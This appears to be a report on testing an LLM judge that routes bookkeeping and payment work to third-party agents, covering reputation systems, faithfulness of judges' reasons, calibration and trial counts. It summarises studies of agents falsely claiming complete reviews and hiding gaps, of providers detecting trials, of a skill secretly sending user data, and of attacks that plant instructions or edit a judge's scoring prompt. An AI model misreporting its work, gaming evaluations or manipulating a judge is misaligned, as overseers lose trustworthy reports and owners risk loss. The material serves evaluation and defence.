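Honest providers also need protection. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a payment system that limits each payment according to a network of trust. It points out that a hostile buyer could deliberately leave negative feedback to use up the trust that honest agents rely on. Proof of payment would not prevent this, because the hostile buyer has paid.

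### Making a false history expensive

A provider can also pay itself through accounts it controls, so proof of payment is not enough to show that a customer is real. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by counting only payments that connect to providers the buyer already uses. Suppose the firm has paid an invoice scanner $100, and another business has paid the same scanner $30 and the bookkeeping agent $50. In one version of the method, this business adds $30 to the agent's rating, the smallest of the three amounts. A provider faking this customer could pay itself the $50 for little more than a transaction fee, but it would lose the $30 paid to the scanner. The researchers prove that an attacker can't raise the rating by more than the amount it pays to outside providers, however many identities it creates.

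One study tested several ratings on 813 buyers in a payment network for AI agents, using the record up to June 2026 to predict which new provider each buyer would pay next.

| Rating based on | Top choice matched the buyer's next new provider | Cost of reaching first place for all buyers | Cost of reaching the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
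| *Anduin*'s best method | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The new method predicts about as well as counting shared customers and is 23 times as expensive to manipulate. Manipulating it would cost $8,259, or 20% of everything the 813 buyers had spent. But most payments in this network are around a cent, and taking first place for the largest buyer would cost only $291, which a dishonest payments agent could recover by diverting one supplier invoice.

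The test also measured buyers' choices rather than the quality of the work they received. If a business paid the bookkeeping agent, found its ledger still wrong and never returned, the payment would count in the agent's favour. New providers have no rating until a connected customer tries them.

### When the provider changes after earning trust

The proof in *Anduin* assumes that no honest customer has paid the attacker's provider, because such a payment would reflect real service. The proof therefore doesn't cover a provider that does good work for months and then turns dishonest, or an honest provider that moves its agent to a cheaper, worse model.

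An average changes slowly after such a change in performance. Suppose the honest bookkeeping agent has succeeded at 90 of 100 jobs, and an update halves its success rate on new jobs to 45%. After 20 more jobs, its record has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.825, and its blended score, with α at 0.7, has fallen from 0.83 to about 0.81. It would still beat the embellished agent. Counting only the last 20 jobs would reveal the drop much sooner, but chance would affect the score more.

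Deposits could give a trusted provider something to lose, but Wei and Li's proposed formula lowers the deposit as performance improves. An agent with a perfect record needs no deposit, although its customers are probably the least careful.

A customer could instead ask for proof of what is running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attestation as a verifiable claim about an agent, such as its model version or its permissions, that others can use without taking the issuer's word for it. A "Verified" label from registration day can't by itself show that the model has since changed. If the bookkeeping agent's provider had to attest the model version with each job, a new version could trigger new trials and lower the weight of the old record.

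A provider may also be able to tell a trial from real work. Invented supplier names or requests from a registry's known address would give the trial away, and the provider could then answer with a better model. An agent could also do the visible task properly while doing something else in the background. Silverfort's skill sent each user's name and network address to the researchers' server while it handled email, and it would have passed a trial that checked only the email. A more demanding trial would use realistic records, arrive unannounced among ordinary jobs, and log everything the agent reads, changes and sends.

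## Do the judge's written reasons show why it chose?

A judge's written reasons often don't show why it chose. In several experiments, irrelevant labels changed judges' verdicts, but most of the judges almost never mentioned the labels in their reasons. Written reasons can still be useful, because a reader can check the claims in them whether or not those claims produced the verdict.

In the invented example at the start of this report, the judge gave the payments agent a score of 0.41 and gave as its reason that the request "does not mention a transfer". An owner who wanted a supplier paid could learn from that reason, but not from the score, how the judge had misread her. If the judge had written that the ledger checker could fix errors, anyone who knew it had read-only access would have spotted the mistake.

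Correa de Sá and colleagues expect more than this from justifications. Their protocol is meant to record the judge's rationale alongside the intention, the negotiated terms, the policies applied and the outcome, so that someone can later reconstruct "why a particular coordination outcome was reached" for accountability, regulation or incident investigation. Such a log would be good evidence of what the judge read and answered, but it would explain the choice only if the written reasons were the ones that led to it. The protocol may also count coherent explanations towards an agent's track record, which could reward an agent for explaining itself smoothly.

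### A plausible reason and a cause

A judge's stated reason is plausible if it makes sense as grounds for the verdict. It caused the verdict if the judge would have decided differently without it. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it reflects what determined the decision. For example, "can post corrections" is a plausible reason for choosing the bookkeeping agent, but the judge may have picked that agent because it was listed first. Even then, the judge would probably have cited corrections as its reason.

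A language model writes one token after another, so a reason written after the score can't have influenced it. A reason written before the score can, but the judge may still leave out whatever else influenced the score.

### Labels that change the verdict

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this with six judge models in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, and gave their choice followed by a brief reason. The researchers attached an invented label to each text, such as that an expert wrote it or that it dated from 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again. The shift in the table is the percentage-point difference in how often the judge chose the first text under the two labellings.

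| Judge | Labels | Texts | Shift | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expert or unknown source | Factual | 18 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | New or old | Factual | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | New or old | Creative | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | New or old | Factual | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Educated or uneducated author | Creative | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Black or white author | Factual | −3 | 46% |

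A shift of 18 points over 100 pairs means at least 18 verdicts changed, yet GPT-4o never mentioned expertise in its reasons. Qwen3 mentioned some labels more often. But it also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons, even though that label barely changed its choices overall, so a mention doesn't prove that a label influenced the choice.

These are older models, and the prompt told them to consider correctness and clarity and to be brief, which did little to elicit any other reasons. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with the same measures and reports that the justifications never mentioned the labels.

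Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for a remedy. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries that were paraphrases of each other, with labels saying that one came from a language model and the other from an older kind of program. The labels were swapped at first. When the models were shown the correct ones, they changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. Having them work through four criteria first made almost no difference. They changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts when they had to write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations, and then score from those notes alone without editing them.

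Some of that improvement probably comes from ties. Models with locked notes called two equivalent summaries equal 82% to 94% of the time, while models that gave a direct verdict almost never did. A tie leaves less for a label to overturn. A tie was the right answer here, but the benefit may be smaller when the candidates really differ. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

In separate trials, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary or made its tone more confident. With the four criteria, 48% to 70% of the explanations echoed the added feature, compared with 15% to 26% with locked notes. A list of criteria may give a model more opportunities to praise length as thoroughness.

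### Influences that appear only in private reasoning

Many newer models write out private reasoning before the visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 12 open models. The experiment tested question answering rather than judging, using 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

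In 55.4% of these cases, words related to the hint appeared only in the private reasoning. They appeared in both the reasoning and the visible answer in 32.4% of cases, and in neither in 11.8%. The reasoning-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A judge's justification corresponds to the visible answer, so a firm should also log the private reasoning if it can.

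The exact percentages should be read with some caution. Some models would have given the same wrong answer without a hint, so in those cases there was no influence to report. Young also searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons, especially in long reasoning. The results also depend on how the models' reasoning is classified. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study, one method put the share of faithful cases at 69.7% and another put it at 82.6%.

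### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

A judge that writes its reason before its verdict can still argue for the wrong answer. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare pairs of answers in seven languages, and checked their verdicts against human preferences. Human readers then saw 390 of the judges' reasons, without the questions or answers, and said which answer each reason favoured. When the judge had chosen the wrong answer, the readers said the reason favoured that answer in 87% of cases and the right answer in 2%.

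A reviewer who checks only whether the reason supports the verdict will therefore miss most errors. These errors are disagreements between the judge and one trained annotator, whose label someone else had reviewed, so some may be differences of taste.

Writing reasons did not reliably improve the verdicts. Agreement with the human labels rose by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale when the judges assessed five qualities together, but fell by 1.5 points when they assessed each separately. The rise came mainly from the three weakest judges, which also gave more usable answers when they had to write reasons, while six of the other nine did worse.

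Sometimes the judge's written reason is more accurate than its score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of models that grade students' mathematics, includes two examples in which the judge named the student's key error but still gave too many points. In the invented run, the judge likewise wrote that the ledger checker "cannot correct them", which rules it out for half of the owner's request, but still gave it 0.78. Software that compares only the score with the threshold of 0.7 would admit the checker.

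### A provider's claim repeated as a finding

Suppose the provider describes the payments agent as matching every transfer to an invoice. The judge might write, "Suitable because it verifies each transfer against an invoice," even though it has only read the provider's claim and hasn't tested it. An accountant who later reads this in the log could easily think the judge had checked the claim, and count the description and the justification as two sources.

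The claim may be unreliable from the moment an agent makes it, even in a report on finished work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues gave 12 models five jobs that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. They compared each agent's final report with the log of what it had opened. One line unique to a file was enough to count it as opened.

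Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. The share of incomplete runs with either problem ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

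Delegating parts of the work to other agents made complete reviews more common. But when Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate, each model still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of its incomplete reviews. The researchers also quote Anthropic's acknowledgment, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

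The researchers designed these jobs to demand thorough reading, so the rates would probably be lower for simple work. The study also tested agents that carry out tasks, not judges that choose between agents. But a judge that reads "reconciled all 400 payments in March" in the bookkeeping agent's report has no better basis for repeating that claim than the tested agents had for theirs. The log of which payments the bookkeeping agent opened would be better evidence than its report.

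### Fluent detail mistaken for evidence

The reader can also be misled when no provider has made a false claim. A judge might explain its choice of the bookkeeping agent by writing that it "compares invoice numbers, dates and amounts, flags duplicates, and posts balanced corrections". Any competent reconciliation involves these steps, and a language model could list them without knowing anything about this agent. The owner may still take the detail as a sign that somebody examined the agent's work.

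Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which assertive wording made answers seem more factual to human raters without making them so. They also cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Neither finding concerns justifications for choosing tools, but the owner is in much the same position as those raters. Longer reasons are not necessarily better either. When the judges in *PRIMEAPE* assessed each quality separately, their reasons averaged 65 words instead of 33, but supported the verdict humans preferred slightly less often (49.6% against 52.0%).

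Models that check other models' work can also be misled by trivial text. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes one in which such text led judges to accept wrong answers up to 80% of the time. Some of the text merely resembled the opening of a reasoned answer.

The survey divides attacks on judges into those made before use, which corrupt the judge's training data or scoring instructions, and those made during use, which add instructions or superficial features to the evaluated text to raise its score. In one study of text-quality judges, it was easier to inflate a single text's score than to change the result of a comparison between two texts, so systems that score each candidate separately may be more vulnerable. The best defense the survey describes against planted instructions was a committee of seven different models, which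 reduced the attacks' success rate to between 10% and 19%.

A judge's written reasons may not reveal that its scoring instructions were altered. In one study in the survey, subtle edits to the instructions reduced judges' accuracy on questions of harm by up to 27.9%, while the judges still did well on the benchmark used to validate them. Independent evaluators rated the edited instructions higher in quality than the originals. A judge could follow such instructions and cite them accurately, and a reviewer who read only the justification would find nothing wrong. The audit log therefore needs to include the instructions the judge was given.

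### Tests a reviewer can run

One test, proposed here, is to delete the stated reason from the candidate's description and score the candidate again. If the judge chose the bookkeeping agent because it posts corrections, removing every mention of corrections should lower its score of 0.82. Any cut might change the score slightly, so the reviewer should also run a separate comparison that deletes only a passage of similar length that the judge didn't cite.

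This takes more than one run because results vary by chance. With the standard deviation of 0.05 assumed earlier, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(2/5), or about 0.032, so chance could easily produce a fall from 0.82 to 0.78. With 25 runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference drops to about 0.014, and chance alone would rarely produce the same fall.

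If a judge's score stays the same when the reason it gave is removed, that doesn't prove the reason was invented. Arunkumar (2026) shows why in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, which examines models' explanations of refusals under seven exact sets of rules. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but if the family had reduced its assets and applied again, the home would still have disqualified it. In six of the seven sets of rules, when several reasons applied, removing any single one almost never changed the decision.

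The payments agent might likewise score low both because nobody asked for a transfer and because it can't edit the ledger. Changing either fact alone might leave the score at 0.41, so the reviewer should also change both together. Arunkumar also found that model judges passed nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct, but a strong judge detected the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A firm that uses a second model to review justifications should probably ask that model what would change the outcome.

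The reviewer can also add an irrelevant boast to one candidate's description and see whether the choice changes. Wang's experiment showed that praise alone can change it, but did not examine the models' reasons. Marioriyad and colleagues provide a method for that, which is to count how many justifications mention the added text. Combining the two methods for tool descriptions is a proposal. The count should cover only the cases in which the choice changed, since a judge that was not swayed by the boast has no reason to mention it.

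A third check tests whether the judge's reason identifies a known flaw. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a grading procedure for judges that compare a correct answer with one containing a planted error. The reason passes only if it identifies that specific error, so general praise for the better answer fails, as does pointing to some other mistake. The firm could adapt this check by adding a limit of 100 payments a month to a bookkeeping agent's description, submitting a request involving 400, and seeing whether the judge's reason mentions the limit.

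The last proposal changes the form of the justification. The judge would have to cite a test result or a record for each claim, or else mark the claim as the provider's word. For the bookkeeping agent, an invented example might look like this:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Finds duplicate payments | Trial on a copy of the ledger: found 9 of 10 |
| Posts correcting entries | Same trial: corrected 8 of the 9 |
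| Cannot send money | Permissions on the firm's bank account |
| Asks before changing an entry | Provider's word |

The owner can now see that only the provider's description supports the claim she may care about most. This approach borrows from the locked notes that Tapwal and colleagues tested. Their judges could quote the summaries they were evaluating, but here a quotation from the provider's description would prove only that the provider wrote it. Software should also look up each cited trial and compare the figures, because the judge could cite a trial that never took place or misreport its result.

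## What test would justify routing consequential work this way?

A test that would justify letting a language model route consequential work must run the candidate tools or agents and check what they did to the ledger and the bank account. Most parts of this test exist in published experiments, but combining them to test routing is this report's proposal.

### What to count

Each trial could give the system a request, a set of candidate tools or agents, a dummy bank account and a copy of a ledger with known errors. The trial's writer would also record what the owner wants, so that a program can check the final ledger and balance against that record.

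The simplest outcome to measure is task success, the share of trials that end with the right ledger and the right balance. The second is how many successes are lost by not choosing the best available candidate, which requires running every candidate on every case. If at least one candidate could do the job in 85 of 100 trials and the system succeeded in 70, routing lost 15 successes, and the other 15 trials would have failed with any candidate. Each candidate should run several times per case, because if each runs only once, the best result may be due to luck.

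A useless list of mismatches and a payment to the wrong supplier count equally as failures in both figures. The test therefore also needs the rate of *harmful misrouting*, the share of trials in which the chosen candidate does something that the owner did not authorise and can't easily undo. *CORA* (2026), a method for agents that operate phone apps, similarly limits the rate of harmful actions among those the agent carries out.

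Agreement with another language model can't replace these measures. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), every model judge tested on one kind of prose performed close to chance but was still confident, so two such judges could agree and both be wrong. Agreement with people is better evidence, but it is easy to misread. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human graders and found that a high correlation with the human scores did not guarantee a top-tier ranking. Research by He and colleagues showed that pooling the labels of people who disagree can make a judge look better than it is.

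A model can still grade a narrow question if people first check how well it does so. For AGENTABSTAIN, Liu and colleagues had a model decide whether an agent had held back, and it disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 4 of 200 responses. In all four, the model judged that the agent had held back and the majority judged that it had not. This is the more dangerous kind of error for the firm because it could hide an unauthorised payment, although the dummy account's balance would reveal the payment.

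### Which cases to include

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang et al., 2025) has several of the features the firm's test needs. It connected 20 models to 28 working servers with 250 tools and tested the models on 104 tasks. Each task has a precise version and a vague one, which leaves out the tools and steps but keeps any numbers the task depends on. The models saw only the vague version, along with more than 100 tools from ten irrelevant servers. The firm could run both versions and measure how much the vagueness lowers the success rate.

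| Case | Right outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The same request, repeated | Same candidate | Published method |
| Candidates in another order | Same candidate | Published method |
| Judge's instructions reworded | Same candidate | Published method |
| Vague request: "fix any errors" | A question to the owner | Adapted from published tests |
| Complete request: "post corrections, send no money" | Bookkeeping agent, no question | Adapted from published tests |
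| Complete request, bookkeeping agent removed | No routing, and an explanation | Adapted from AGENTABSTAIN |
| Praise added to one description | Same candidate | Published method |
| Payments agent falsely described as correcting ledgers | No money leaves the account | Proposed here |

The system should get credit for the complete request only if it also declines the version with no suitable candidate, as in AGENTABSTAIN. In the last row, the judge may be unable to detect the lie, so the trial tests whether the rest of the system prevents the damage.

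Testing the judge alone would miss failures at other stages. Suppose retrieval finds a suitable candidate for 90% of requests, the admission threshold keeps it 95% of the time, the judge then picks it 85% of the time, and it completes the task 90% of the time. The system then completes 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 65%, of requests, although each stage succeeds at least 85% of the time. The trials should also include questions to a simulated owner, who answers according to the recorded intention. They should test the system's fallback for when no candidate passes, because a fallback that lowers the threshold without reporting it could cancel the benefit of every earlier check.

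Software can easily check whether each tool call is valid, but validity is weak evidence that the model completed the task. In *MCP-Bench*, Llama 3.1 8B named a real tool in 96.1% of its calls but scored only 0.26 out of 1 for fulfilling the task. GPT-5 named a real tool in 100% of its calls and scored 0.68. A model graded task fulfilment, and its scores were averaged over five runs with the scoring criteria in different orders. This reduces order effects, but the scores still depend on one model's judgment.

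### Examining the judge as a measuring instrument

A smaller check can first show whether the judge's scores are steady enough to justify running thousands of trials. Exam designers use *item response theory* to separate a student's ability from the properties of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) applied it to seven judges in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They treated the text or image being judged as the student, and each wording of the judge's instructions as an exam question. The wordings were the original and versions with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms.

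In their model, the probability that wording p leads the judge to give item j a score of at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aₚ(θⱼ − bₚₖ)))

Here θⱼ is the item's underlying quality, which is the same under every wording. The cutoff bₚₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of at least k, and aₚ measures how sharply its scores respond to quality. If a = 2 and the cutoff for a score of 4 is b = 0.5, an item of quality 1 has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a typo in the instructions moved the cutoff to 1, that chance would fall to 50%, although the item had not changed.

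Choi and colleagues derive two checks from this that need no human ratings:

- **Prompt consistency.** They measure how widely the estimated quality varies among items with the same score, then compare this figure across the wordings. Its standard deviation should be less than 10% of its mean.
- **Marginal reliability.** This is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates. It should be above 0.7.

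No judge passed both checks on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but failed on their coherence, where its prompt consistency was 29%. A firm could try two changes in an afternoon. More detailed instructions generally made scores steadier across prompt wordings, and replacing a 3-point scale with a 5-point one raised reliability on three dialogue criteria from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95.

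Choi and colleagues compare a judge with people only after these checks, and their results for images show why that comparison is necessary. The judges' reliability on images was between 0.80 and 0.96, yet their scores had almost no correlation with human scores, so they were apparently measuring something other than what the people were rating.

To use the method for routing, the firm could have the judge score pairings of requests and candidates from 1 to 5, then compare the estimated quality with success in the trials, though this adaptation is untested. The method works only for rating scales and doesn't model position bias, so the shuffled cases remain necessary. The 10% and 0.7 limits are conventions borrowed from other fields, and the first figure is a rough estimate because it is based on only four wordings.

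### Turning a score into a decision

Even a consistent score must be converted to a probability before it can justify an action. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared open models' confidence with their results on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while average error ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident on the tasks where they were most often wrong.

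Calibration corrects this with records of finished work. Suppose 124 of 200 trials with scores between 0.80 and 0.85 succeeded. The bookkeeping agent's score of 0.82 then corresponds to a success probability of about 62%, give or take seven points.

Whether 62% is enough depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability of success, B the gain from success and L the loss from failure, and suppose that doing nothing gains and loses nothing. Routing has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

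p > L / (B + L)

With invented values for the firm's three kinds of work, the rule gives very different limits:

| Work | B | L | Route only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| List mismatches | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Post corrections to a ledger with a backup | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Send a payment | 1 | 50 | 98% |

Taken at face value, 0.82 would justify letting the bookkeeping agent post corrections, but the calibrated 62% does not. The table also shows why a single admission threshold of 0.7 can't suit all three kinds of work.

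The rule changes when the system can ask the owner. If asking reduces the benefit by c but guarantees success, acting without asking is better only if p exceeds 1 − c/(B + L). For posting corrections, a c of 0.1 raises the minimum p from 67% to 97%. This somewhat overstates the case for asking, since the agent may fail even when it knows what she wants.

The rule also treats all failures as equally bad, which is another reason to measure harm separately from failure. If an unfinished payment job does no damage but a harmful misroute loses 50 times what a success gains, then with a success rate of 90% the system should act only if the chance of harm is below 0.9/50, or 1.8%.

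### Letting the judge abstain, with a guarantee

A judge that must choose every time is unlikely to reach 98%, but one that may decline some cases could come closer on the rest. Kotte traces the theory behind this option to work by Chow in 1970. Newer methods use past cases to set the cutoff for declining, so that the error rate among accepted cases stays below a target with a stated confidence.

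*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this to judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. A judge gives its verdict at once if it is confident. Otherwise it searches the web and tries again, and abstains if it is still unsure. The researchers set the two confidence cutoffs on half of the data and measured errors on the other half, repeating this over 100 random splits. Average error among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and benchmark.

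The system had to abstain often to meet a strict target. With a 20% error target, adding the search raised the share of cases one judge could decide from 7% to 82% on a difficult benchmark. With a 5% target, the judges accepted between 0% and 21% of cases, depending on the combination. A payment that needs 98% accuracy would require an even stricter target.

Badshah and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same population. The proof is for a pair of cutoffs fixed in advance, but the main procedure searches many pairs for the one that accepts the most cases. They also report a stricter variant that corrects for this search, and a firm relying on the guarantee should use that variant.

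Choosing among many candidates is closer to routing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, have a judge pick the best of 5, 10 or 20 texts in two steps. On past cases, they record where the judge ranked the text that people preferred. If that text was in the top three in 90% of cases, with a small correction for sample size, the shortlist for a new case is the judge's top three. The judge then picks the top text only if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, and otherwise abstains.

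With ten texts and both steps of the two-step method set to 90%, the target is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement with people. GPT-OSS 120B agreed with people in 54% to 60% of cases when it had to choose every time. With the two-step method, it chose in 64% to 72% of cases and agreed with people in 88% to 90% of those. A single confidence cutoff worked less well as the number of texts grew. In one test, it met its target in 82% of random splits with five texts and 50% with twenty, while the two-step method stayed above 90%.

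This result also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases and that each case has exactly one best option, which isn't true when two bookkeeping agents would do equally well. The full guarantee further assumes that a larger lead never makes the shortlist more likely to omit the best option, an assumption Li and colleagues checked on their data. Most importantly, the guarantee concerns what people prefer, so the firm would have to recalibrate the method using data on which candidate succeeded.

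Abstention also has a minimum price. Kotte shows that if a system errs on a share μ of all cases and its target is t, it must abstain on at least

(μ − t) / (1 − t)

A judge that is wrong on 20% of requests and must be wrong on no more than 2% has to decline at least 18%, even if it declines only requests it would have got wrong. If its confidence is a poor predictor of its errors, it has to decline many more. Passing low-confidence cases to a stronger model, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* describes, has the same weakness, because mistakes made with high confidence never reach the stronger model.

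A guarantee about the average error rate can also hide the failures that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate fields of a tool call, such as the payee of a transfer or the text of an email. About 12% of the fields in its data set the destination of an action, so a 1% limit on errors across all fields could allow about 8% of destinations to be wrong. Similarly, if 2% of the firm's requests involve payments, an overall harmful error rate of 0.1% could mean that one payment request in twenty goes wrong.

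The remedy is a separate error limit for each class of risk, but each class then needs enough cases of its own. In the method Rahman and colleagues use, the smallest error rate that n cases can support is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% for payments requires at least 999 payment cases. That limit applies to the average over possible calibration samples, and being 95% confident that the tested system meets it requires more cases.

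### How many trials are enough

If the true rate of harmful misrouting is h, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − h)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for h gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, or about 0.1% for 3,000 trials with no harmful misroutes. Badshah and colleagues use the general form of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also works when some trials contain errors. A single harmful misroute in 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and bringing it back to 0.1% would take about 4,750 trials in total, with no further misroutes.

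Whether 0.1% is good enough again depends on the size of the loss. If a harmful misroute loses 50 times what a success gains, a 0.1% rate means an expected loss of at most 5% of that gain per request, which is tolerable. If it loses 5,000 times as much as a success gains, the expected loss could be five times the gain. The firm would then need a bound below 0.02%, which takes about 15,000 trials without a harmful misroute.

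The trials must be independent, and variants of the same request are not. A tester who writes 300 requests and runs each in ten versions gets 3,000 results, but at worst these count as only 300 independent trials, which puts the bound at about 1%. The requests must also be representative, so sampling them from what owners have typed would be better than having a model write them from the candidates' descriptions.

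The owner can't collect this evidence alone. She sends the request once a month, so 3,000 live cases would take 250 years. A marketplace or a large accounting firm could run the trials on copies of many firms' ledgers, but the owner would then have to judge whether those ledgers resemble hers.

Even a perfect result would not show that the judge can resist a provider that adapts to it. The bound describes an average over the descriptions in the test, but a provider can keep trying new descriptions until one misleads the judge. If one description in a thousand does so, a provider that tries 3,000 independent versions has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and can then use it for every request. A separate test should therefore give people or models a fixed number of attempts to mislead the system, and report the worst result along with the number of attempts.

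The calculation gives no reason to assume that a new judge model has the same error rate as the old one. Changing the set of candidates also creates choices that the trials never included. For example, adding a second payments agent with a vaguer description could lead the judge to send it requests that the original three candidates handled safely.

### When to test again

The full test should run again when anyone changes the judge model, its instructions, the retrieval method or the threshold, adds a candidate, or changes a candidate's description, model or permissions. Some of these changes happen without notice, so a smaller test should also run on a schedule.

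A fixed set of 100 varied cases would quickly reveal a large rise in harmful misroutes. If their rate had risen to 5%, the set would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one. At 0.5%, five times the old bound, the chance would be only 39%. The test can therefore give a reason to stop the system, but passing it does not show that the original bound still holds.

Evidence on how long a calibration lasts is mixed. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months, most of the top results had changed, but the error rate stayed below the target with the old cutoffs. Kotte moved cutoffs from one dataset to another in cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target, and 14 of the 16 transfers failed to meet the target. The difference is plausible because Badshah and colleagues kept the same questions and only the evidence changed. For the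 firm, a new month's invoices from the same suppliers are probably closer to the change Badshah and colleagues tested, while a move into foreign currencies is probably closer to Kotte's change of dataset.

Continuous monitoring is possible if the system learns how each case turned out. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) gives a procedure that keeps testing its cutoffs while the model changes, and releases an answer only under a cutoff that has passed. However, it checks the result of every round, including rounds where it withheld the answer. The firm can do that with a trial on a copied ledger, but it can't observe the result of a real payment it never sent.

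### Requirements by stakes

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agentic AI (*Agentic AI cyber guidance*, 2026). According to Digital Watch Observatory's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, it warns about insecure third-party tools and agents with too many privileges, and recommends deploying agents gradually and keeping human approval for high-impact actions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises considering agentic AI only when the boundaries of its decisions are explicit and someone can test, monitor and manage the risks.

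Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) comes closest to addressing delegation in its June addendum on agentic AI. It tells government agencies to monitor the whole system, including third-party agents and tools, and to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions. An agency that followed this advice would still have to monitor the payments agent after the judge had chosen it, rather than leave that to the agent's provider.

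Terms such as "high-risk" still leave an organisation to decide how much evidence each kind of work needs. The following levels are proposed here for the firm:

| Work | Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing mismatches | 60 | 5% | Account without write access |
| Posting corrections | 300 | 1% | Backup, calibrated scores, test with misleading descriptions |
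| Sending payments | 3,000, all involving payments | 0.1% | As for corrections, plus the owner's approval of every payee and amount |

The conditions in the last column may matter more than the trials. If the firm's bank allowed the agent to pay only existing suppliers, up to a small limit, the loss from a mistake might fall from 50 to 2, and the required probability of success from 98% to 67%. Setting such a limit takes minutes, whereas showing a success rate of at least 98% takes 149 successes without a failure. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes writing such limits into an authorisation profile for each deployed agent, which the organisation can enforce and review as the system changes.

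Human approval needs its own test. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, warns in its framework for agentic AI that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, becomes a bigger concern as agents grow more capable. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of human oversight. The firm could put 20 wrong payments among the real ones awaiting approval, with the bank connection blocked for those 20, and count how many the owner stops. If she stops 18, her approval removes about 90% of the remaining risk, but if she stops only five, the firm has little reason to count it as a safeguard.
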